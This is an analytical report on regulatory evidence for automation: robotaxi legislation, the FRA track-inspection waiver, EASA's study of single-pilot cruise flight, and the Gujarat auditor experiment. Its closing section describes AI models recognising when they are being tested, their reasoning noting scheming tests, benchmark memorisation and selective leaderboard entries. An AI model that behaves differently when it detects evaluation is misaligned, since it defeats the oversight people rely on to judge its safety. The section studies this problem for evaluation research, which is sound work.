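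A House panel advanced the bill by 12 to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Representative Debbie Dingell, originally a co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against it, though she expected the parties to agree eventually. In June, Holland & Knight (2026) considered it unclear whether the full committee would reach an agreement. By then, a separate transport bill with federal rules for driverless trucks and other commercial vehicles had passed its own committee by 62 to 2.

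Requiring a safety case would give regulators evidence that they now mostly lack, but having to make a document available is a much weaker requirement than having to get approval. Testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, Brooks (2026) objected that under an earlier draft, companies could begin commercial service without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". The draft also required less crash reporting than NHTSA already does. If the final law overrides state permits without creating a federal one, nobody will have the power that California used against Cruise, and NHTSA will have to rely on investigations and recalls.

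Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a self-driving vehicle before anyone can legally use it as one. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false safety information or to withhold information they need. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is more demanding than the comparison Waymo publishes, because Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers.

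It would be hard to prove from crash rates that a robotaxi meets the British standard, since nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover. Waymo has compared its software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard, but it says it can't turn that model into a crash rate. Waymo's own crash rate is far enough below the average driver's that the missing rate may not matter much on the streets where it already operates. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, Waymo's rate would still be about 64 percent lower than theirs.

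## Requests to reduce track inspectors and second pilots

Waymo's cars share the streets with human drivers, so anyone can keep comparing the two. The comparison gets harder when an industry is allowed to remove people whose work the law requires, because fewer of them remain. American railways have asked to cut most of their visual track inspections, and aircraft makers have proposed letting one of an airliner's two pilots sleep during the cruise. The American railway regulator has allowed a smaller cut to gather evidence, while Europe's aviation regulator wants evidence before it allows the change.

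### What track-geometry measurement detects

A track geometry measurement system uses sensors mounted on a locomotive, a staffed car or an unstaffed boxcar to record the shape of the track as the vehicle passes. It measures the distance between the rails, the difference in their height, how fast that difference changes along the track, and whether each rail bends sideways or dips. A person can easily miss such deviations, especially those that appear only under the weight of a train.

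The system does not examine the parts that hold the track together. It records a broken tie or a missing spike only once the defect changes the shape of the track, and it does not detect a tree lying across the rails. Twelve senators who opposed the railways' request counted 17 kinds of problem besides geometry that inspectors look for and that could derail a train, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2025). The railways concede in the Association of American Railroads' *AAR ATI Waiver Request Fact Sheet* (2025) that people are best at assessing vegetation and the places where tracks cross or divide.

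The association cites a test in which machines found 200 times more defects than people did. The track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), says machines can detect only 26 percent of track defects. The union's figure seems to be based on the defects that inspectors found, so it would understate the share of geometry defects if inspectors miss many of them.

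Either side could cite April 2026 figures from the railway CSX. BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) reports that inspectors found 252 defects, none of them in the track's geometry, while the machines found 60 geometry defects. On those figures the two methods barely overlap, which is a good reason to use both rather than replace one with the other.

### The request and the waiver

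Federal rules require a person to inspect most busy track twice a week. In April 2025 the association asked for a waiver to reduce this to twice a month. On 5 December the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA, 2025) granted a narrower, five-year waiver.

| | Ordinary rule | Railways' request | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Geometry measurement | No general requirement | Once a month | Once a month |
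| Time to repair the track or restrict trains after a machine finds a defect | Not applicable | 72 hours, or 48 for serious defects | 24 hours, or immediately for serious defects |
| If the track exceeds the defect limits | Not applicable | Full inspections resume after two months | Full inspections resume the next week |
| Average wait before an inspector's next visit | 1.75 days | 7.6 days | 3.5 days |

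The last row assumes evenly spaced visits and defects that appear at random times. For a defect that only a person can find, the waiver doubles the average wait for the next visit, and the railways' request would have more than quadrupled it.

The FRA did not simply do as the industry asked, and it had also refused a request from Norfolk Southern in 2022. But it declined to hold a public hearing on the 2025 request, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) presented the waiver as a way to "complement" visual inspections, although it lets railways halve them.

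The railways say that extended tests by BNSF and Norfolk Southern showed safety improving even when people inspected the track only twice a month, according to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*. The FRA approved test programmes at all the largest railways in 2018, but several never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum, so their results could not show whether a cut was safe. An advisory group met 11 times to review the programmes and closed in March 2024 without agreement. The FRA concluded only that the machines had potential safety benefits.

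The Long Island Rail Road is a longer precedent, having inspected its track once a week under a waiver since the 1970s, with a staffed geometry car making quarterly runs. Its record offers some reassurance about weekly inspection, though the FRA notes that commuter railways differ significantly from freight lines in equipment and operations.

### The defect limits

American rules sort track into classes, with tighter tolerances for faster trains. Under the waiver, a geometry defect is a deviation that would leave the track meeting only the standards of a lower, slower class. A serious defect is one that would lower the track by at least two classes. Railways must have no more than 2.0 geometry defects and 0.1 serious defects per 100 miles tested. If a group of routes exceeds either limit, inspectors must resume visiting it twice a week until its defect rates are back within the limits.

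Whether a flaw in the track counts as a defect depends on the speed limit, so a railway could avoid a defect by lowering the limit on a bad stretch just before the measuring run and raising it afterwards without repairing the track. The FRA's decision bans this. It encourages railways to impose speed restrictions before the run, but they can't lift them until they have repaired the track. They have to show the repair record only if the FRA asks for it.

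The FRA may also run its own measuring vehicles over the same routes and compare the results. This is the best independent check in the waiver, but the agency has not committed to a specific number of runs.

More seriously, both limits cover only what the machines can detect. If halving the visits let more broken ties go unnoticed, the geometry figures would still look healthy until enough ties had failed for the rails to shift. The automatic return to full inspection therefore gives little protection against the harm that critics of the waiver predict. Evidence of that harm would have to come from derailments or from what inspectors find on their remaining visits.

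The limits also depend on how a railway groups its routes, and each railway decides this for itself. CSX put 40 subdivisions with about 4,500 miles of track into one group. In April its machines tested 26,730 miles, counting repeat runs. Over that distance the limits would allow 534 geometry defects and 26 serious ones. CSX had 60 geometry defects and one serious one, so it could have had almost nine times as many geometry defects before the waiver required full inspections again.

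Union Pacific divided about 2,200 miles into ten groups, an average of 220 miles each. One serious defect found in a single run over a group of that size would exceed the limit. Three of its routes exceeded the limit in the first month, possibly because of one serious defect on each, though BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) treats this as a warning sign. The rule is much stricter for small groups than for large ones, and it's hard to see a safety reason for the difference.

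### Optional evidence

The railways had told the FRA that the waiver would lead to earlier detection of defects, fewer injuries to inspectors and more efficient operations. The agency replied that it "needs data to confirm these specific conclusions", but it then made collecting those data optional, and CSX declined to collect them.

The FRA reasoned that preventing derailments is the main benefit, and every railway must report derailments. A railway that doesn't collect the optional data can't use its record as proof of the other benefits, but its cut in inspections still goes ahead, so it has little reason to run a study that might turn out badly. Railways that expect good results are the most likely to volunteer, which would make the reported results look better than those of the industry as a whole.

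The reporting requirements are much stronger. Each month, railways must report every inspection, defect, missed run and derailment, along with the causes of derailments due to the track. The FRA then publishes the reports with its own analysis, so outsiders will be able to see far more than NHTSA or RDW originally disclosed about Tesla.

They may still lack the raw measurements. Railway staff review the data first and can dismiss a reading as an error. The 24-hour deadline starts only once they confirm the defect. BMWED complains that Union Pacific and BNSF submitted summaries instead of full geometry data before starting, so nobody outside the railways could check those judgements. Railway officials said that in April, CSX's inspectors could not find a third of the defects the machines had reported. Some of those were probably false alarms, but others may have been visible only under load.

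### First results

Union Pacific began inspecting less often on 29 March 2026, and BNSF followed on its southern routes on 5 April. CSX planned to start on 1 July. The union estimated that the waiver would by then cover almost a third of the largest railways' track.

In the first month's reports from Union Pacific and BNSF, the union BMWED counted about 3,573 defects found by people and 454 found by machines. The first-month figures on the union's website add up to lower totals for both. Even if the totals matched, their ratio would show little, because inspectors look for many more kinds of defect than machines do, and some defects are more likely than others to derail a train.

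Two other details support the union's case better. BNSF missed more than 1,000 miles of the required monthly machine testing that was supposed to make up for the lost inspector visits, and Union Pacific missed more than 100. In the records BNSF submitted before it started, inspectors had found at least 42 serious geometry defects and the machines only 10. If the two counts cover the same track and period, inspectors sometimes catch defects that the machines miss, even though the machines are supposed to excel at finding this kind.

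Union Pacific reported three derailments on its waiver routes in just over a month. The company says in *What data shows about modern track inspections and rail safety* that the track has caused no derailments on those routes under the waiver, and that the machines have found more than 200 geometry defects since March. The first claim is consistent with the three derailments, which could have had other causes. But a few months without a track-caused derailment on 2,200 miles is weak evidence that the waiver is safe unless one knows how many to expect there with two inspections a week.

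Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect on 2 August on its line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, and trains derailed there on 11 August and 23 October. Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reported that the company says it has not reduced visual inspections in the region. If so, reduced inspections did not cause the derailments, but by the FRA's reasoning the line also can't provide evidence for the railways' case that fewer inspections would be safe.

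### One pilot in the cruise

European rules require two pilots on every passenger jet. Aircraft makers approached the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, with a concept called *extended minimum-crew operations*. One pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, which could reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights. EASA commissioned research by a consortium that included the Dutch and German aerospace centres. The main question was whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

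Pilots may already nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. The researchers studied a much longer break of about two and a half hours.

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in an Airbus A320 simulator. *Sleep inertia* is the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. The team wanted ten crews to fly two scenarios each but recruited only five, which flew one each. The pilots arrived at 3:00 a.m. At 6:30 a.m. the first officer put on a sleeping mask and the captain took over alone.

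For three of the crews, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the rest period, in which the first officers slept for 99 minutes on average. They faced the same fire 40 minutes after the rest period ended.

The woken crews dealt with the fire about as quickly as the rested crews, but an experiment with only five crews could hardly have detected a difference. Even if all three woken crews had been slower than both rested crews, that result would occur by chance one time in ten. The individual cases are more informative. One woken first officer did not feel fit to act, and the captain had to do the work alone, successfully but with more effort. Four of the five crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep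 while in charge of the aircraft.

A second experiment, in an A350 simulator, tested how pilots handled emergencies alone. One pilot dealing with a sick passenger made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only when the second pilot came back. Pilots who called their colleague early had a lighter workload than those who waited. Almost all participants worried about having nobody to check their decisions.

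### What the second pilot provides

When a pilot falls ill at the controls, the colleague in the next seat will usually notice. In an old simulator study of subtle incapacitation, noticing took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and averaged 90 seconds. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) argue in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that any replacement for that colleague must perform about as well, and they found no instrument that could. A camera may spot closing eyes, but a colleague can also notice strange decisions and ask a question.

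If cabin crew looked in every 15 minutes, they would discover a sudden collapse after seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as a colleague takes. They might not recognise confusion at all. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

The second pilot also catches ordinary mistakes. Software could check some predictable tasks, such as following the right procedure, but the researchers concluded that current technology can't cross-check every decision. A pilot flying alone would have to check their own work, and people are bad at spotting their own errors.

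Waking the colleague doesn't restore a full crew immediately. Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, so the makers' concept keeps the woken pilot away from the controls for a recovery period. Most participants in the emergency experiment found this rule hard to obey, and several thought it unrealistic when the sleeper was the captain. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people may be able to act for only 15 seconds, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time. The researchers also noted that healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, which is less than the solo period.

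### The missing details

The makers said their new aircraft would carry systems to detect pilot incapacitation, but did not say how these would work or what they could detect. They also gave no details of the systems meant to help pilots brief each other at the start and end of a rest period. Rutten and colleagues wrote repeatedly that, without these details, they could not estimate how well such systems would work.

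EASA concluded that the research could not sufficiently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, taking current cockpits as the reference. This is much weaker than a finding that the concept is dangerous. Manufacturers could reasonably object that the researchers assessed the wrong cockpit, since nobody had proposed to fly this way without new equipment. But they could have supplied the new designs for assessment. If the designs were not ready, it was too early to ask for approval.

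EASA depended on the manufacturers for information, as the FAA had with MCAS, but it treated missing information as a reason not to proceed. A regulator that does this gives applicants a strong incentive to disclose more.

EASA has changed its rulemaking accordingly. It will concentrate on developing and evaluating new cockpit technology in flights with two pilots, under the 2025 edition of its safety plan. It may reconsider smaller crews in the longer term, but only if experience in those flights shows that the technology improves safety.

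### Proof before or after removal

The FRA has a serious argument for letting railways cut inspections before anyone has proved that it is safe. Nobody can directly observe how a railway performs with fewer inspections until it cuts some. *Automated track inspection goes national*, from AII, a think tank that supports the waiver, similarly argues that a national programme will produce concrete data. If the railways are right, each year of delay also means some avoidable derailments and more inspectors injured beside the track.

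But much of that benefit doesn't require the cut. BMWED points out that railways were always free to run geometry machines as often as they liked. The senators wanted the FRA to require the machines and keep the inspectors. They also cited the National Transportation Safety Board, which wrote after investigating a 2021 derailment in Montana that automated inspections "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track."

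Norfolk Southern (2025) expected significant safety benefits from combining geometry measurement with fewer visual inspections than the rules require. This may well be safer than two visits a week with little measurement, but the union compares it with two visits a week and frequent measurement. If derailments fall under the waiver, that will support the railways' comparison, but the added measurement could explain the whole improvement. To find out whether the second weekly visit matters, the FRA would have to measure similar routes equally often and inspect half of them twice a week. Ideally it would choose that half at random, but the waiver lets railways choose the routes.

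Without removing any inspectors, the FRA could also estimate how much longer defects would go undetected if inspections were less frequent. It could take the records from routes inspected twice a week and leave out every second visit. This would not show which of the delayed defects would have derailed a train, or whether inspectors would look more carefully if they came less often. Answering those questions may eventually require a real reduction in inspections, but a trial would be easier to justify after this analysis.

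EASA's approach has the advantage that a second pilot is there when the new equipment fails. An incapacitation monitor can run on ordinary flights, and researchers can compare its alarms with what the other pilot noticed. The evidence will accumulate slowly, though, because pilots rarely collapse. It will also be incomplete, because flying beside a colleague is different from being alone for two hours, and the final report found no good evidence about how such long periods alone affect a pilot's performance. Manufacturers could fairly complain if EASA demanded proof that only solo flying can provide. Better simulator studies, with far more than five crews, would be the obvious way to supply some of the missing evidence.

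The stakes are also higher for airliners. The FRA can restore twice-weekly track inspections within days, and an inspector will still visit within a week of a missed defect. If an airliner's only pilot collapses during an emergency, nobody can replace them in time, and hundreds of people could die, so it makes sense to demand more proof before removing the second pilot. But railways could easily have collected better evidence, and the FRA could have required the optional data before allowing fewer inspections.

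### From a partial cut to a larger one

Both proposals were meant to allow for further reductions. The aircraft makers said that letting one pilot sleep was a step that could lead to flights with only one pilot throughout. The Federal Railroad Administration wants railways to demonstrate weekly inspection widely "before further reductions are considered", and will review after the first year whether to allow them.

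Small steps limit the damage from a mistake, but success at one step can be weak evidence about the next. For example, a fault that only a person can see might take ten days to become dangerous. Weekly inspections will catch it in time, but with only two inspections a month it will sometimes derail a train, and the records from the weekly inspections would contain no sign of that risk. Solo cruise flight is similarly limited as a test of single-pilot airliners, because the solo pilot can still wake someone up.

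As one sensible precaution, the FRA requires railways to compare the state of their track each year with its state immediately before the waiver. This keeps the original standard on record even if weekly inspection starts to seem normal.

Some members of Congress want to rule out further cuts. The *Secure Tracks Act*, from the Office of Senator Baldwin, would legally require two visual inspections a week on main lines built for all but the slowest trains, and *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* proposed the same minimum. Either measure would stop the FRA from approving a series of small reductions. The FRA would also need a new act of Congress to reduce inspections, even if the evidence for doing so became excellent.

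## An experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

European carmakers pay the test bodies that measure their emissions, and American railways review their own track data before they report a defect. Such arrangements may bias the evidence, but the bias is hard to measure because outsiders can rarely see what the same auditor would have reported if someone else had been paying. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that comes close to providing that comparison. For two years, the researchers changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at about half of 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat.

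### The old audit market

Since 1996 a court order has required many of Gujarat's more polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The system had sensible safeguards on paper: auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

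But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

### What the researchers changed

The researchers put 233 plants under new rules and left the other 240 as a control group. They randomly assigned auditors to the 233 plants and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings, unannounced, to check whether the auditors had reported truthfully. In these *backchecks*, the staff measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor.

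In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late that year the colleges also backchecked a sample of control plants, without warning the auditors that they might. These measurements made it possible to compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

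### False readings

In the control group, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulates in boiler smoke, but the backchecks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

| | Plants that chose and paid their auditor | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
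| Auditors' particulate readings at 75 to 100 percent of the limit | 73 percent | 39 percent |
| Backcheck readings in the same range | 19 percent | 14 percent |
| Extra readings that auditors put within the limit, compared with backchecks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Readings can bunch under a limit without fraud, because plants might clean up just enough to pass or a captured regulator might have set the limit where most plants already were. The backchecks would then have bunched there too, and they didn't. Auditors also failed to report how clean some very clean plants were, presumably because making up a passing number cost less than taking a measurement.

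The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. By the paper's estimates, the excess of such reports disappeared for air pollutants but remained at about 11 percentage points for water pollutants. Auditors still reported too many particulate readings just under the limit, so the reform did not make them fully honest.

### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.41. The estimate depends heavily on a few extremely dirty control plants. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11, although the researchers had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

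Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the researchers' longer account for their funder, reports that one standard measure of organic waste in water averaged about 300 milligrams per litre at control plants and 150 at plants under the new rules. The limit for plants that discharge without further treatment is 30. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, reports a 28 percent cut in "air and water pollutants", but the journal article found no statistically significant fall in air pollution.

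The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for exceeding a limit by less than half, but it made such threats in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold. So the dirtiest plants were the most likely to face these threats if their auditor reported honestly.

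### Separating the parts of the package

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They thought the sample was too small to test the parts separately, and that some parts would fail on their own. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, an auditor who faced backchecks would still win business by being known as lenient.

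Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it worked under the new rules. This is strong evidence that incentives changed behaviour, rather than the new system simply attracting more honest auditors, though a firm could have sent its better teams to the plants under the new rules. The difference is in the same direction in a stricter comparison, which subtracts the backcheck from each reading, but it is not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

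Higher pay alone is also an unlikely explanation. Auditors earned about 21,000 rupees more per plant under the new rules, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that actually doing the work cost an extra 26,000. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

Reported pollution had been falling at plants under the new rules, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group just as the accuracy bonus began. The researchers conclude that the bonus made auditors more accurate. That is plausible, but they did not randomise its timing. At about the same time, auditors also learned how the formula scored their first-year readings, and the number of audit firms working under the new rules rose from 18 to 27. Any of these changes might have raised the reported figures.

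### More inspections

The researchers ran a second experiment alongside the first, hiring retired pollution board staff to inspect some plants more often. Inspections rose from 1.4 to 3.1 a year and citations more than doubled. But costly penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, did not rise significantly. In the preliminary analysis by Duflo and colleagues, pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

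The two estimates are too imprecise to show that honest audits work better than frequent inspections. Still, the result suggests that more oversight may not change a company's behaviour. The extra inspections may mostly have found mild offenders, whom the regulator seldom punished, or heavy polluters it already knew about.

### Evidence from other audits

An Italian reform provides better evidence about who should choose the auditor. Until 2011, mayors chose the professionals who checked their town's budget. Under a new law, auditors were instead chosen by lottery, starting in each town when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used the staggered dates to compare towns that already had a randomly assigned auditor with towns still waiting for one.

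Before the lottery, mayors reappointed 57 percent of auditors for a second term, and 7 percent of auditors shared a surname with a local politician. After the lottery, both figures fell to 1 percent. Towns' net surpluses rose by 8 percent and their debt repayments by 9 percent. Property tax revenue rose by more than 20 percent, mainly because towns taxed property they had previously missed.

The effect was larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for reappointment, which suggests that the prospect of future business influences auditors as well as the current fee. The Italian study measures towns' finances rather than auditors' truthfulness, but it is relevant because these auditors advise on budgets and exercise judgement. Independence therefore seems to help even when nobody can check the auditor's work by repeating a measurement.

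*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid instead of the buyer, and when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before. Nobody randomised these arrangements, and better-run factories may be more willing to pay for an audit. The study counts only reported violations, so it can't directly show how many the auditors missed.

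Auditors with more training in auditing found more violations, but those with better academic credentials did not, according to *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), a summary by the same researchers.

Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in the agencies' methods alone would be unlikely to produce this result.

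### The reform in ordinary administration

The pollution board's leadership approved the reform in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audit scheme, did not approve the changes until 2015. That year the board introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants began paying a fixed fee. J-PAL's press release at the time, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, said that auditors' work would also be double-checked.

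By 2019 the on-site backchecks had not started. Officials were reading the audit reports themselves instead, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. A former official said the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked money or staff, or met resistance from existing auditors.

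Gujarat had therefore kept the parts that software could handle and dropped the backchecks, which needed people in the field. In the experiment, backchecks had cost only about $180 per plant per year. Without them the board can't easily tell whether an auditor took a reading or invented it, so the experiment's 80 percent figure is not a good guide to how well the adopted scheme works.

India's Comptroller and Auditor General later reviewed audit reports from 26 industrial units for 2017 to 2019. It found that some of the auditors' air readings did not match the board's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors (CAG, *Other important issues*, 2022). Pollution varies from day to day, so the mismatches don't prove dishonesty, but the board needed to investigate them and had little capacity to do so. The number of permits it had granted under the main pollution laws more than tripled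 between 2008 and 2020, while the number of samples it analysed rose by only a quarter. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts.

National rules followed in August 2025. They require random assignment, but they also let auditors accept audits assigned by a project's own developer, and they leave fees to later guidelines (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). A designated agency must monitor auditors' performance, though the rule assigning it this task doesn't specify how. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reported that almost half the posts at state pollution boards were vacant, and quoted a former board chairman as saying that the authorities would still have to act on the auditors' findings.

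Italy also partly reversed its reform in 2019, when large towns regained the right to appoint the head of their audit committee. Some of the people being audited will obviously oppose an auditor's independence, and they can get a reform undone even when it works.

### How far the result carries to automation

Any maker that hires its own certifier creates the same basic incentive, and the Gujarat experiment is good evidence that this incentive can corrupt even simple measurements. But we shouldn't expect the same 80 percent improvement in automation. Gujarat's auditors could often have reported the right numbers by doing the work. Much of the dispute over Tesla's and Waymo's safety statistics is about what they should be compared with and what data is missing, and an honest, independent auditor can also get those questions wrong.

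Random assignment also needs a pool of competent auditors. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and more of them volunteered than the experiment could use. If only three firms understand a new driving system, each will still hope for consulting work from the company it audits, even if a lottery assigns them. A wider lottery may pick a firm that doesn't know the technology. Vannutelli found that Italian towns improved more when their randomly assigned auditor had more expertise, so a regulator could lose some of the benefit of independence by assigning auditors who know too little.

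An auditor who needs months to learn a complex system should probably stay for several years, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. But in the supply-chain audits, familiarity seemed to make auditors more lenient. A fixed term of a few years without reappointment, as in Italy, seems a reasonable compromise.

Backchecks would be harder still. The colleges could return to the same chimney with the same instruments and compare the readings. Some evidence about automation can be checked in a similar way. The Federal Railroad Administration can run its own measuring vehicles over a railway's routes, and the insurers' institute reread Waymo's crash reports. A second team could also repeat a random fifth of RDW's tests of Tesla's system, which would take about 600 hours at the original pace. But it couldn't repeat a judgement that a safety case has covered every important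 hazard. It could only make its own assessment, and a disagreement wouldn't show which team was wrong.

Even a perfect backcheck shows only that an auditor reported a measurement correctly. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day, which is one reason to make backchecks unannounced. An unannounced laboratory test would still not have exposed Volkswagen's software, because it detected when a car was being tested.

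## AI models that behave differently when tested

Many AI models can recognise when they are being tested, and some then behave differently. Nobody programmed them to recognise tests, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that detected emissions tests. The developer may also have fitted the model to the test, which is an older problem for certifiers who rely on test scores.

### Training on the questions

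Developers compare models using *benchmarks*, fixed sets of problems that are usually scored automatically. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard benchmark for programming. Its 500 problems come from real faults in open-source software. The model reads a description of the fault and writes a fix, which has to pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released this version in 2024 and tracks such skills as part of its safety framework.

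In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many of the tests were unfair. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an older OpenAI model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests, for example, rejected any fix that didn't use a function name the description never mentioned. The flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the whole set, so a model working only from the descriptions would struggle to score much above 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

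The other reason is that the models' training data included the answers. The problems and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used one model to test whether three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized the problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible.

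The answers could easily have entered the training data with the rest of the public code, so none of this shows that a developer cheated. The scores would mislead a certifier either way, and OpenAI did not estimate how many points memorization had added. Finding a better benchmark is also hard. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken.

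### Entering a special version

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors enter a question and choose between answers from two anonymous models. Memorising old questions helps less here, but a developer can still choose which version of a model to enter.

In April 2025 Meta announced that its new Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on a leaderboard of AI models, putting it in second place. Willison, who at first missed the distinction, pointed out in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the entry was an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta had released. The released model later came 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in TechEdt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the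 entry's name.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had also tested 27 private versions on the leaderboard shortly before the release. Some developers could test as many versions as they liked and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor of Meta, but they also tried this themselves. They entered one model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

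The 17-point gap between the identical copies is well within the margin of error, so luck can explain it. But a developer who publishes only the best score benefits from that luck. If random error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points above their true level on average.

These problems have fairly simple remedies. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score and limit the number of private entries. A certifier could also insist on testing the version customers will get.

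### How often models recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the model. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench*, a study with co-authors from the British government's AI Security Institute. They collected records of 413 tests and 333 real uses, showed them to 12 models, and asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to assess the model.

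The main measure is roughly how often a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would give 50 percent. Scores ranged from 76 percent, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, to 89 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's traffic.

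Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes mention there that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are a lower bound on how often the models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

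Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on this activity could tell test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, though an accuracy of just over 70 percent would be enough to count as telling them apart.

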